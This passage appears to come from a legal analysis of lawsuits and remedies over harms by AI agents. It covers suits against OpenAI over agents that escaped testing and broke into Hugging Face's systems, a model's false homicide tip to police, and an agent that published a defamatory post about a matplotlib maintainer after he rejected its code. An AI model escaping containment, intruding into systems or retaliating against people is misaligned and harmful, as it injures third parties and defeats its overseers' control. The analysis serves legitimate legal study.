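Hugging Face would avoid most of LASST's difficulties. It owns or leases the systems that the agents entered, so it could sue directly under the access statutes and claim its losses. It could also plead negligence. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because this "obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons.

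Hugging Face's chief executive has asked OpenAI, outside court, for the agents' records and 100 million dollars' worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when the article appeared, and nothing obliged it to. A court would be unlikely to award 100 million dollars unless Hugging Face could prove losses on that scale, so an informal demand may be worth more to it than a judgment. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security. Nvidia, a major supplier to AI companies including OpenAI, has bought Hugging Face for 19.93 billion dollars, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, but that may have had no bearing on the decision to make the demand outside court.

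Hugging Face still has time to sue, since the federal statute allows two years and California's allows three. Others can sue without it, but its silence leaves the best-placed victim out of the first cases.

| | LASST | California | Hugging Face, if it sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Unfair competition, borrowing the access statute | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Access statutes and negligence |
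| Plaintiff's own loss | Some lost money or property | None needed | Needed |
| OpenAI's state of mind | Knowledge, unless "unfair" is enough | Carelessness may be enough | Knowledge under the statutes, carelessness in negligence |
| Orders | Injunction | Injunction and abatement | Injunction |
| Money | Legal fees | Civil penalties and surrendered profits | Its losses, perhaps with legal fees |

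### California's answer to talk of "rogue" AI

Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without enough monitoring, and of misleading people about how safely it tested them. He doesn't have to show that the state lost anything or that anyone at the company knew about the attack. The complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

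This is a sensible way to plead around the agents' autonomy. Under AB 316, OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did. Bonta replies that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and missed weeks of signs that its agents had escaped. On his account, the agents' independence makes OpenAI look worse, because the company had publicly said that such systems needed containment.

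*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument may help OpenAI politically, but it is legally risky because a problem that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. It also doesn't help OpenAI much that other laboratories may be no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can lag behind what care requires.

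Pusateri also pointed to the steps OpenAI has taken since July, including the published reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. Bonta, however, says that in the same period OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had earlier called LASST's suit "completely without merit". Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still explaining his reasons for suing in a newsletter of 22 November.

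### From hog pens to opioids

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safe air or an open road. Traditional examples include a hog pen in a town and explosives stored near houses. California's Civil Code defines it more broadly, as a nuisance that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. A public official can ask a court to order abatement, which means the person responsible must remove the danger or pay for its removal.

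Since the 1990s, American governments have used the doctrine against whole industries. Several states included it in their suits to recover the cost of treating smokers. A federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim in 1997. The next year, the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, so the theory went largely untested in court.

In the opioid cases, governments argued that drug companies and pharmacies had created a nuisance by flooding communities with painkillers. The companies have agreed to pay more than 50 billion dollars in settlements, but governments have done much worse in the states' highest courts. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay 465 million dollars, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. Two Ohio counties won about 650 million dollars from pharmacy chains, but Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that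 the state's product liability statute barred such claims.

California courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the state's Court of Appeal held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. The companies later settled for $305 million. But an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers in 2021, so a California plaintiff can't count on winning.

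Oklahoma's judges refused to extend public nuisance because they feared it would make manufacturers liable without limit for how people use lawful goods. Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against paint companies in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it hurt children. It also thought that many separate injuries to private people don't add up to the violation of a public right. Critics of extending public nuisance add that judges end up regulating an industry that legislators have chosen to leave alone.

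Some of these objections are weak against OpenAI. Bonta's nuisance claim concerns what the company did in its own test environment, not a chatbot sold as a harmful product that customers misused. That conduct is closer to storing explosives than to selling paint, and OpenAI can stop its tests whenever it likes. The objection about public rights is more serious. An intrusion at Hugging Face violates Hugging Face's rights, and it isn't obvious that a dozen more intrusions add up to a public injury. Bonta answers that the danger extends to anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

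OpenAI can also reasonably argue that the tests are valuable, because a laboratory can't learn how dangerous a model is if the safeguards stay on, and the public benefits from knowing. That justifies removing the filters, but not monitoring the tests so loosely that an attack lasting more than two days went unnoticed.

### Where the money would go

The state asks for penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counts, the total is 200,000 dollars. If each of the 700 agents counts, it is 1.75 million. OpenAI could easily pay either sum. But if a court counted each person who received a misleading assurance about safety, a million recipients could cost the company up to 2.5 billion. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of 302 million dollars against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic implants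 by counting the company's deceptive communications. The claim that OpenAI misled people could therefore bring far larger penalties than the claim that its agents attacked anyone.

Disgorgement is harder to calculate. OpenAI was not selling the experimental models, so the tests produced no income. Bonta could argue that careless testing saved money or brought products to market sooner, but he would have to put a figure on the advantage. Under a state law in force since 2024, surrendered profits go into a fund for victims of consumer fraud, and civil penalties go to public authorities, so Hugging Face would receive neither. If the court ordered refunds for misled customers, OpenAI's subscribers might be paid while the organisations its agents attacked were not.

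Abatement comes closest to helping the victims. In the lead paint case, the companies' money was meant to make homes safe, and a court could likewise make OpenAI pay to find and repair the damage its agents did. But abatement deals with a continuing danger and doesn't compensate anyone for income already lost.

A private person can sue over a public nuisance if it has injured her in a different way from everyone else. An English judge explained the rule in 1535 with the example of a rider who falls into a trench that someone has dug across the highway. The café owner could use the rule if an agent that escaped from a laboratory had deleted her bookings, since most people would only have been put at risk. Lost income alone may not be enough. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court rejected claims by shops that had lost trade when a building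 collapse closed the streets around them, because the whole neighbourhood had suffered in the same way. The café owner would therefore stress that the agent deleted her records in particular.

### A false tip to the police

Hugging Face could sue. It is much harder to find a plaintiff for the false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. The police department's computers are meant to receive such messages, so on the reasoning of *Intel v. Hamidi* there was no trespass. Such a tip can waste detectives' time without anyone being hurt or losing property, which rules out a product claim and leaves a negligence claim for purely financial loss.

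Another obstacle for the city is that many American courts don't let a government recover the ordinary cost of its emergency services from whoever made them necessary. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a railway pay for an evacuation after tank cars derailed, reasoning that taxpayers normally bear such costs unless a legislature decides otherwise. Philadelphia itself failed in 2002 when it sued gun manufacturers over the cost of gun violence, partly on a public nuisance theory. One false tip is even less likely to count as a public nuisance, because it doesn't affect a considerable number of people.

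A real person named in a false tip has a better claim, since an accusation of murder is among the most defamatory statements. But Pennsylvania's courts have protected people who make statements to the police in order to start a prosecution, even false ones, so that witnesses are not afraid to come forward. That reason hardly applies to a model, but a court would first have to agree. She would also have to prove fault, and if the police dropped the tip without telling her, she might never learn of it.

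The criminal law on false reports is no easier to apply, because it generally requires somebody to have known that the report was false. Many cities charge burglar alarm owners a fixed fee for repeated false call-outs, whether or not the owner was careless. They could charge the operators of AI agents in the same way. The fee would be small, but the city would only have to prove whose agent sent the tip, not fault or loss.

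## Can a court order stop an AI system?

LASST and California both want injunctions against OpenAI. A judge who grants one will address it to the company, because a fine cannot deter software. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees and "agents", and anyone who helps them while knowing of the order. The rule is much older than AI agents, and "agents" here means people and companies that act for somebody else. When the video service Cameo sued OpenAI for using its name in the video generator Sora, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025), restrained OpenAI and its officers, directors and employees.

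Michalski (2018) proposed giving courts *in robotam* jurisdiction, meaning jurisdiction over robots themselves. This might help settle which courts can hear a case about a machine, but a judge would still need a person to punish if the machine disobeyed.

### What a claimant has to show

The modern American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006). The appeals court for patents had been granting permanent injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won at trial. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that practice and required the winner to show four things:

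- she has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money and other legal remedies cannot adequately compensate her;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order;
- an order would not harm the public interest.

The café owner would struggle with the first two for the 400 bookings, since 12,000 euros would make up for the lost income. An order would help only with what the agent might do next, so she would need evidence that it was likely to come back. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a man unconscious, but the Supreme Court refused to let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that officers would probably choke him again. A person whose system was entered once by an escaped agent has the same problem.

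A claimant who wants an order before trial must also show that she will probably win. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, holding that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. The Ninth Circuit applied this stricter test when it set aside Amazon's injunction against Perplexity. The judges rejected the hacking claim and found that the other factors also favoured Perplexity, according to Retail Insight Network. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that an order would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". AI companies will probably cite that sentence for years, but it should carry less weight when a company's agents broke into a stranger's computer, because no customer chose the break-in.

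An injunction must also state specifically what the defendant may not do. That was easy in the Cameo dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee barred OpenAI from using that name, or a confusingly similar one, for anything in Sora while the lawsuit proceeds. But appeals courts have thrown out orders that simply told a company not to discriminate, or not to break the Clean Water Act. One order LASST wants would stop OpenAI from "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices", as Lotz reports, which comes close to telling the company to obey the law.

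### When the agent breaks the order anyway

A court enforces an injunction through contempt. In federal court, civil contempt does not require intent, but criminal contempt requires wilful disobedience. The Supreme Court explained in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that civil contempt is meant to secure obedience and compensate the other side, so the defendant's reasons for disobeying don't matter. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Court added that a judge should not find civil contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covered the conduct, so a vague order protects the defendant.

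Suppose a federal court orders the rival café's manager to keep his agent out of the owner's booking system. He adds that rule to the agent's instructions, and the agent obeys it in 999 runs out of 1,000. If he runs it 200 times a day, it will break the order about once every five days, and his good intentions will not excuse him. He can argue that he took every reasonable step, a defense the Ninth Circuit accepts for a few technical violations. But he could have blocked the booking site's address on his network or turned the agent off.

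Anyone who controls an agent and can suspend it will find it hard to claim that compliance was impossible. If nobody can make the agent reliable enough to comply with an order not to do something, that order becomes, in practice, an order to suspend it. A laboratory might have to stop testing its models with internet access, even if the judge never mentioned testing.

California state courts are less strict. They treat contempt much like a crime and require wilful disobedience, and the penalty of up to 6,000 dollars for violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law applies only to intentional violations. LASST sued in a California state court, so an accidental breach by one of OpenAI's agents might cost the company little. A second breach would be harder to excuse if OpenAI had learned of the first and kept the agents running.

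### Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots*

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, explain why remedies designed for people can have unintended effects on machines. They begin with a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in, so the drone learned that leaving the circle was a good way to reach the middle. The engineers had failed to describe what they wanted, and Lemley and Casey doubt that judges will do better.

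People read sensible exceptions into an order. If a court forbids a landowner to cut timber, nobody will punish him for felling a rotten tree that is about to hit a neighbour's house. Lemley and Casey expected a robot to follow the order literally. A judge who tells a self-driving car never to hit a pedestrian in effect puts that goal above all others, and the car might avoid ordinary streets altogether. In another of their examples, a court forbids sentencing software to consider gender. Men reoffend more often, so the software overestimates the risk that women pose.

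The person who receives the order may also be unable to carry it out. Most owners lack the skill, and perhaps the legal right, to change the software, so a court may only be able to make them stop using the robot or ask the supplier to make the change.

Lemley and Casey see a similar flaw in deterrence. Fear of prison or disgrace influences people, but a machine responds to a sanction only if its designers build it into the machine's calculations. Suppose a car's software correctly values an accident at $1 million, and juries start awarding $5 million to punish the maker. If the designers enter the higher figure, the car will take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

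Lemley and Casey's proposals mostly give the defendant more flexibility. They would have courts order a precise result, such as stopping the car if the chance that a pedestrian will step out exceeds 0.2 per cent, and leave the code to the company. Courts should also allow time for testing, because hurried code is often bad. Since many machines receive updates over the internet, one order can also fix those that customers already own. For damages, Lemley and Casey would pay less attention to moral blame and make companies bear the costs their machines impose. They suggest comparing each robot's safety with that of similar robots, and perhaps shutting down the worst 10 per cent every year.

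The last resort in Lemley and Casey's "Remedies for Robots" is the "robot death penalty", which means destroying the code in every copy, because punishing one of many identical robots achieves nothing. They would reserve it for machines that clearly do more harm than good when no milder remedy would work.

Literal-mindedness is a smaller problem than it looked in 2019, because agents built on language models accept instructions in plain English and can usually recognise the rotten tree as an exception. But Lemley and Casey thought that a robot would be virtually certain to obey an injunction once someone had translated it into code. After Mythos 5's behaviour in the British test, a judge can no longer assume that an agent which understands an order will follow it.

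The argument about deterrence seems weaker when the defendant is a company, because the people who decide how to train and release its models can fear fines.

Lemley and Casey speculated that some robots might one day have a right not to be shut down without due process. According to the Vermont Judiciary, a litigant named Brunell asked for an emergency order against software updates that he said would end four AI "entities". The court noted that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy that courts grant only when the right to it is clear.

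### From a bar on access to deletion

| Order | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on access | Keeps its agents out of a named system | Protects one victim at a time |
| Outside monitoring | Lets independent experts inspect its logs and tests | The experts depend on what the company records |
| Suspension | Stops running the agent until it meets set conditions | Users lose the benefits too |
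| Deletion of data | Erases what it wrongly collected | The model keeps what it learned |
| Deletion of a model | Destroys every copy it controls | Can be far out of proportion to the wrong |
| Removal of learned information | Alters the model so that it no longer knows something | Often hides the information without removing it |

The 2002 settlement of the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft is a useful precedent for outside monitoring. It created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. Courts have also appointed outsiders to supervise prisons and school districts, though Lemley and Casey warn that those orders tended to grow more detailed as general instructions failed. For a laboratory whose agents have escaped dozens of times, outside monitoring may still be better than relying on the laboratory's own account.

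The US Federal Trade Commission has gone furthest in requiring deletion. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading customers about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photos and any models it had developed with its users' pictures. Deleting the models matters because a company that can keep them has little reason to avoid taking the data. The Commission had made a similar demand of Cambridge Analytica in 2019, and it later used the remedy against the diet company WW and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid also accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

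Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, never answered the complaint, and the other companies settled, so these cases give little evidence of what a judge would order after a trial. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion can be grossly disproportionate, because a company may lose a whole model over data that contributed almost nothing to it. The New York Times has asked a court to make OpenAI and Microsoft destroy models trained on its articles. Anthropic's settlement with book authors required it to destroy pirated files but not its models.

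The Commission's reasoning also fits escaped agents poorly. A laboratory may have trained the agent entirely on lawful data, in which case deletion would not take back any wrongful gains. Its purpose would be to prevent further harm, as when a dangerous dog is put down, and a court would have to ask whether containing the agent would be enough.

### Can a model forget?

Removing one item from a trained model is technically harder than deleting the whole model, although it sounds like a milder remedy. Retraining without the item works, but it is extremely expensive for a leading model. Bourtoule and colleagues showed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) that a developer can reduce this expense by training separate components on separate slices of data and retraining only the component whose slice contained the item. Developers of large language models do not usually train them this way.

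Methods that adjust the finished model need less computing, but the results have been poor. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several that tried to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the knowledge the researchers meant to remove. When the team stored the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to make a model easier to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained supposedly forgetful models on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on the rest, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge.

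Leaving material out of the training data works better than trying to remove it from a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological threats, and their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that material. But cases usually reach court after training has finished. Until methods improve, a company may be unable to comply with an order to make a model forget someone, but it can comply with an order to block certain answers on a service it runs. An agent's habit of breaking into computers is harder still to remove, because it may not come from any particular documents.

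Nobody can recall weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once the public has downloaded them. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. A court can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but the order generally does not bind strangers who already hold copies. In Lemley and Casey's example, a judge can have cars on the road repaired through updates, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore updates.

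### Orders against speech

American courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government gave up the case after another newspaper published similar information. Anyone who wants an order against the release of model weights faces the same constitutional objection and the same practical risk that the material will come out elsewhere.

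After a trial, narrower orders are possible. The California Supreme Court held in *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007) that a judge could forbid a woman from repeating statements about a bar that the court had found defamatory, but could not stop her from complaining to the authorities. The café owner could seek such an order against the operator, but the model may phrase the accusation differently next time, and a ban on "anything similar" could be too vague to enforce. An order against the website that carries the post is harder to get. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the same court refused to make Yelp remove reviews after a lawyer had won a judgment against the reviewer, and most of the judges in the majority relied on Section 230.

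Whether an order against software restricts speech depends partly on what the order targets. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that computer code is speech, but held that the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. On that reasoning, a court could ban letting agents into other people's computers with little difficulty, but would have great difficulty banning a chatbot's opinions. The free-speech argument has also reached damages cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports one over the Florida State University shooting.

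### The suit to halt frontier development

The largest request so far came on 12 November 2026, when four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin leads the case, and LASST's founder is among the lawyers. The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

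The advocacy groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law, as LASST does, and say they had to divert staff from other work. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which resembles California's definition of a nuisance.

Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases much of its case on the defendants' own statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic also told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Citing this securities filing is clever because it helps to show that damages would be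 an inadequate remedy. The plaintiffs also cite recent incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

The companies can reply that Amodei was describing AI's whole future, while a judge considering a preliminary order asks about harm before trial. A one-in-four chance of harm would also fall short of "likely" in federal court. California's state courts use a more flexible test, in which a stronger showing on one part of the case can make up for a weaker one on the other, so the figure could count for more in a San Francisco state court. A legal test that ignored a 25 per cent chance of disaster would be hard to defend, because the expected loss is enormous.

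The terms of the order are a bigger obstacle. A judge would have to define "more capable" for models that improve at some tasks and get worse at others, and decide how much human involvement stops research from being autonomous. California judges may also decline an unfair competition case that would require them to act as regulators. An order would bind five developer groups while their competitors carried on, so it might change who leads the field without making anyone safer. The plaintiffs can answer that no court lets a polluter continue because other factories also pollute. A narrower order, such as one against testing hacking agents with open internet access and no live monitoring, would be much easier to draft and justify.

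The defendants had not responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### Florida's request

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI in the Highlands County circuit court, where the state's suit against the company continues. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the central demand, that OpenAI stop developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails". Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT, end the collection of young children's data without parental consent, and stop the company from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. The state also objects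 to ChatGPT's use of the first person and the way it prolongs conversations.

Some of these demands are much stronger than others. A judge can tell whether OpenAI is collecting data from children under 13 without consent. The demand for third-party-approved guardrails is vaguer, because it doesn't specify who the third party is or what it would have to approve. A ban on the word "I" would raise a First Amendment problem.

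Uthmeier's best rhetorical point is that OpenAI has publicly supported limits on AI. According to the motion, the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders asked for rules that bind everybody, and that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, repeated that position in reply. A company can consistently want its whole industry to slow down while refusing to slow down alone.

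OpenAI could argue that an order is unnecessary because, as Walker and Lotz also report, it had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Courts are wary of that argument, since a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again, but the claimant must still show a real danger that it will. OpenAI can also object that a Florida judge should not control research in California under a statute that protects consumers in Florida.

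Florida's evidence includes the Hugging Face attack and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known harm outside the companies. This evidence is a stronger basis for an order about how OpenAI tests its agents than for a halt to all new models. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

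## What remains when nobody can be identified?

A court can tell OpenAI how to test its agents because OpenAI has a known address and lawyers who respond. Many other agents run on rented servers or home computers, under account names that don't reveal who set them up. People harmed by these agents must identify the operator, get help from a company that hosts the agent or its posts, or bring a claim against a thing rather than a person.

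### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language that users download about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the code takes part. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, and Shambaugh rejected it because the account belonged to an AI agent.

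The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also recorded this at the time. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post called him insecure and prejudiced, used personal information from around the internet and presented invented details as facts. Nobody claimed the agent, so he analysed its public activity. He found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that a program was running, but a person could still have told it to retaliate.

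The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The operator had told the agent to keep a blog and usually answered its messages in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that instruction was added.

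Shambaugh thinks it 75 per cent likely that the agent wrote the attack without anyone instructing it or approving the text. He gives 20 per cent to the operator having directed or approved it, and 5 per cent to a human having posed as an agent. The speed and length of the posts support the first explanation. But nobody can verify the operator's account, and the only independent record is the agent's activity on GitHub, which hosted its code and blog.

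### Whom could he have sued?

In the first week, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed operator, GitHub or the developer of the model. GitHub had the strongest defence, because American law protects websites that host other people's posts. The nearest precedent for suing a developer was the Walters case. Tedone (2026) says in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the case failed on fairly conventional grounds and left larger questions open. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so Shambaugh could not have known whose model wrote the post.

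The operator's statement made Shambaugh's case much stronger. An operator who tells an agent to blog, and not to ask before responding, has arguably authorised its posts, which matters in England. In the United States, the same instructions are evidence of carelessness. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) distinguishes responsibility for a statement from responsibility for a system that can produce it, and suggests that the second may fit better when no human chose the words. The operator's account matches the second kind well. Shambaugh would still have needed a false statement of fact, because American law protects opinions such as "insecure".

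But he still did not know whom to sue. The agent's account went inactive soon afterwards, so an injunction would have had little to stop. He could still claim damages, but England and many American states allow only one year to sue for defamation. In California's state courts, a plaintiff who sues an unnamed defendant in time can usually add the name after the deadline. Most federal courts do not allow this if her only reason for the delay is that she did not know the name.

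Shambaugh doesn't seem to have wanted a lawsuit. He had clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. Removing a post can destroy evidence, so a victim who wants one taken down should first ask the host to save a copy.

Before anyone had claimed the agent, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site, which readers could identify as responsible, admitted within days that AI had produced the quotations, withdrew the article and apologised.

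### Unmasking John Doe

Most American courts let a plaintiff sue "John Doe" and then use subpoenas to identify him. Usually the first subpoena gets the user's internet address from the website, and the second gets the customer's name from the internet provider. If the agent runs on a rented server, the second subpoena goes to the hosting company, which may have payment details. The model provider may have them too, unless the operator runs a downloaded model. Companies delete connection logs, so a victim should immediately demand that they be preserved. Federal law generally stops email and hosting providers from giving private litigants the contents of communications, so the victim may learn the operator's name without seeing the agent's instructions.

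Courts make plaintiffs do more when the unknown person was speaking, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. The leading test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company tried to unmask its critics on a Yahoo message board and failed. As internetcases' *Anonymous sender of beer pong email gets to remain unknown* summarises it, the plaintiff must:

- try to notify the speaker and allow time to object;
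- identify the exact statements;
- produce enough evidence on each element of the claim to support it if nobody answers.

The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity, though the details vary by state. According to Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018), Pennsylvania also requires a sworn statement that the request is necessary and made in good faith, while Maryland's highest court thought a summary judgment standard too burdensome.

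The third requirement is hard to meet for a victim who must show that the operator was at fault, since she can't know what an unknown person knew. For this reason, Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) that public figures need not prove actual malice at this stage. More often, the obstacle is that the statements are insults rather than claims of fact. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California court protected a poster's identity because it read his crude remarks about a company executive as mere abuse. A court might have read much of MJ Rathbun's post the same way.

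An operator who says the agent's words were not his has a weaker claim to anonymity, because he would be asserting a right to speak anonymously while denying that he was the speaker. A judge might still protect his anonymity, to avoid identifying people based on a disputed claim about authorship.

### English orders against persons unknown

English courts can order a company innocently involved in a wrong to reveal who committed it. The House of Lords established this in *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), when a patent owner wanted the customs authorities to name importers. The claimant must show an arguable wrong and a need for the information, and normally pays the company's costs.

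A claimant can also sue "persons unknown", but only if she can bring the claim to their attention. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver because there was no way to serve the claim on him. Unnamed squatters can be sued because the claimant can pin the papers to the door. By analogy, a claimant could serve an anonymous operator through the agent's mailbox if the operator reads it, but probably not if nobody does.

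The UK Supreme Court went further for injunctions in *Wolverhampton City Council and others v London Gypsies and Travellers and others* (2023), which concerned council orders against unauthorised camps, addressed to people who had not yet arrived or threatened to. The court held that judges may make such "newcomer" injunctions where there is a compelling need that other remedies do not meet. The applicant must advertise the application, tell the court about anything a newcomer might say against it, and display the order at the site. The order must not last too long or cover too large an area, and anyone affected can ask the court to change it. UK Human Rights Blog's *A newcomer to the world of injunctions* (2023) explains that these orders operate against the whole world, so the court did not need the earlier theory that a person becomes a defendant by breaking the order.

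Conventus Law's *UK Supreme Court confirms availability of courts to grant newcomer injunctions* predicts that newcomer injunctions will matter for cyber-crime as well as land. A booking platform could seek an order against anyone whose agent enters its system without permission, and display the order on its login page. The agent would probably read the notice before its operator did. Punishment for contempt requires knowledge of the order, so an operator who never looked at the agent's logs could claim not to have known about it.

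### Notices to hosts, and their immunities

A victim who only wants the post removed may not need to identify the operator. In the United States, however, Section 230 protects a website that leaves the post up after she complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. Zeran complained repeatedly, but the court still held AOL immune. An injunction against the author doesn't necessarily help. One lawyer obtained an injunction against a reviewer but still couldn't make Yelp remove the reviews.

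Section 230 gives websites immunity for information that another "person or entity" is responsible for creating, and an AI agent is legally neither. A website could lose that immunity if a court found that no human or company was responsible for an agent's post, but a court would more likely treat the agent's unknown operator as the responsible person.

Copyright falls outside Section 230. If the agent used a photograph that the victim took herself, she can send the host a copyright notice, and the host risks liability if it ignores her. She can also get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify the alleged infringer, without first filing a lawsuit. The subpoena is a cheap way to find an operator, but judges have begun to check such requests for misuse. In 2022 a federal judge in California refused to make Twitter identify a user who had posted pictures to criticise a billionaire, because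 the copyright claim looked like a pretext.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it receives a sufficiently clear notice and fails to act promptly. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about a fake advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. It held that the Romanian marketplace that ran the advertisement was itself responsible under data protection law and should have checked the advertiser's identity before publishing such sensitive information.

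England has a defamation procedure that suits abandoned agents unusually well. If the victim cannot identify the author, the website can keep a special defence by forwarding her complaint within 48 hours. The author then has five days to reply with a name and postal address. If the author doesn't reply, or the website has no way to contact the author, the website must remove the post within another 48 hours. An agent that reads its own email could reply with an invented name, but the website must disregard details that are obviously false. English courts can also hear a claim against a secondary publisher when suing the author is not reasonably practicable. These rules have little force against a website with no presence in England, since American courts will not enforce a foreign libel judgment that conflicts with the First Amendment or Section 230.

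### Suing the thing

In an action *in rem*, the claimant proceeds against an object, and the judgment binds everyone with an interest in that object. Alexander and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the object responsible. The US government's 1828 case against 422 casks of wine just let a court decide who should have the wine, even if the owner was absent or unknown.

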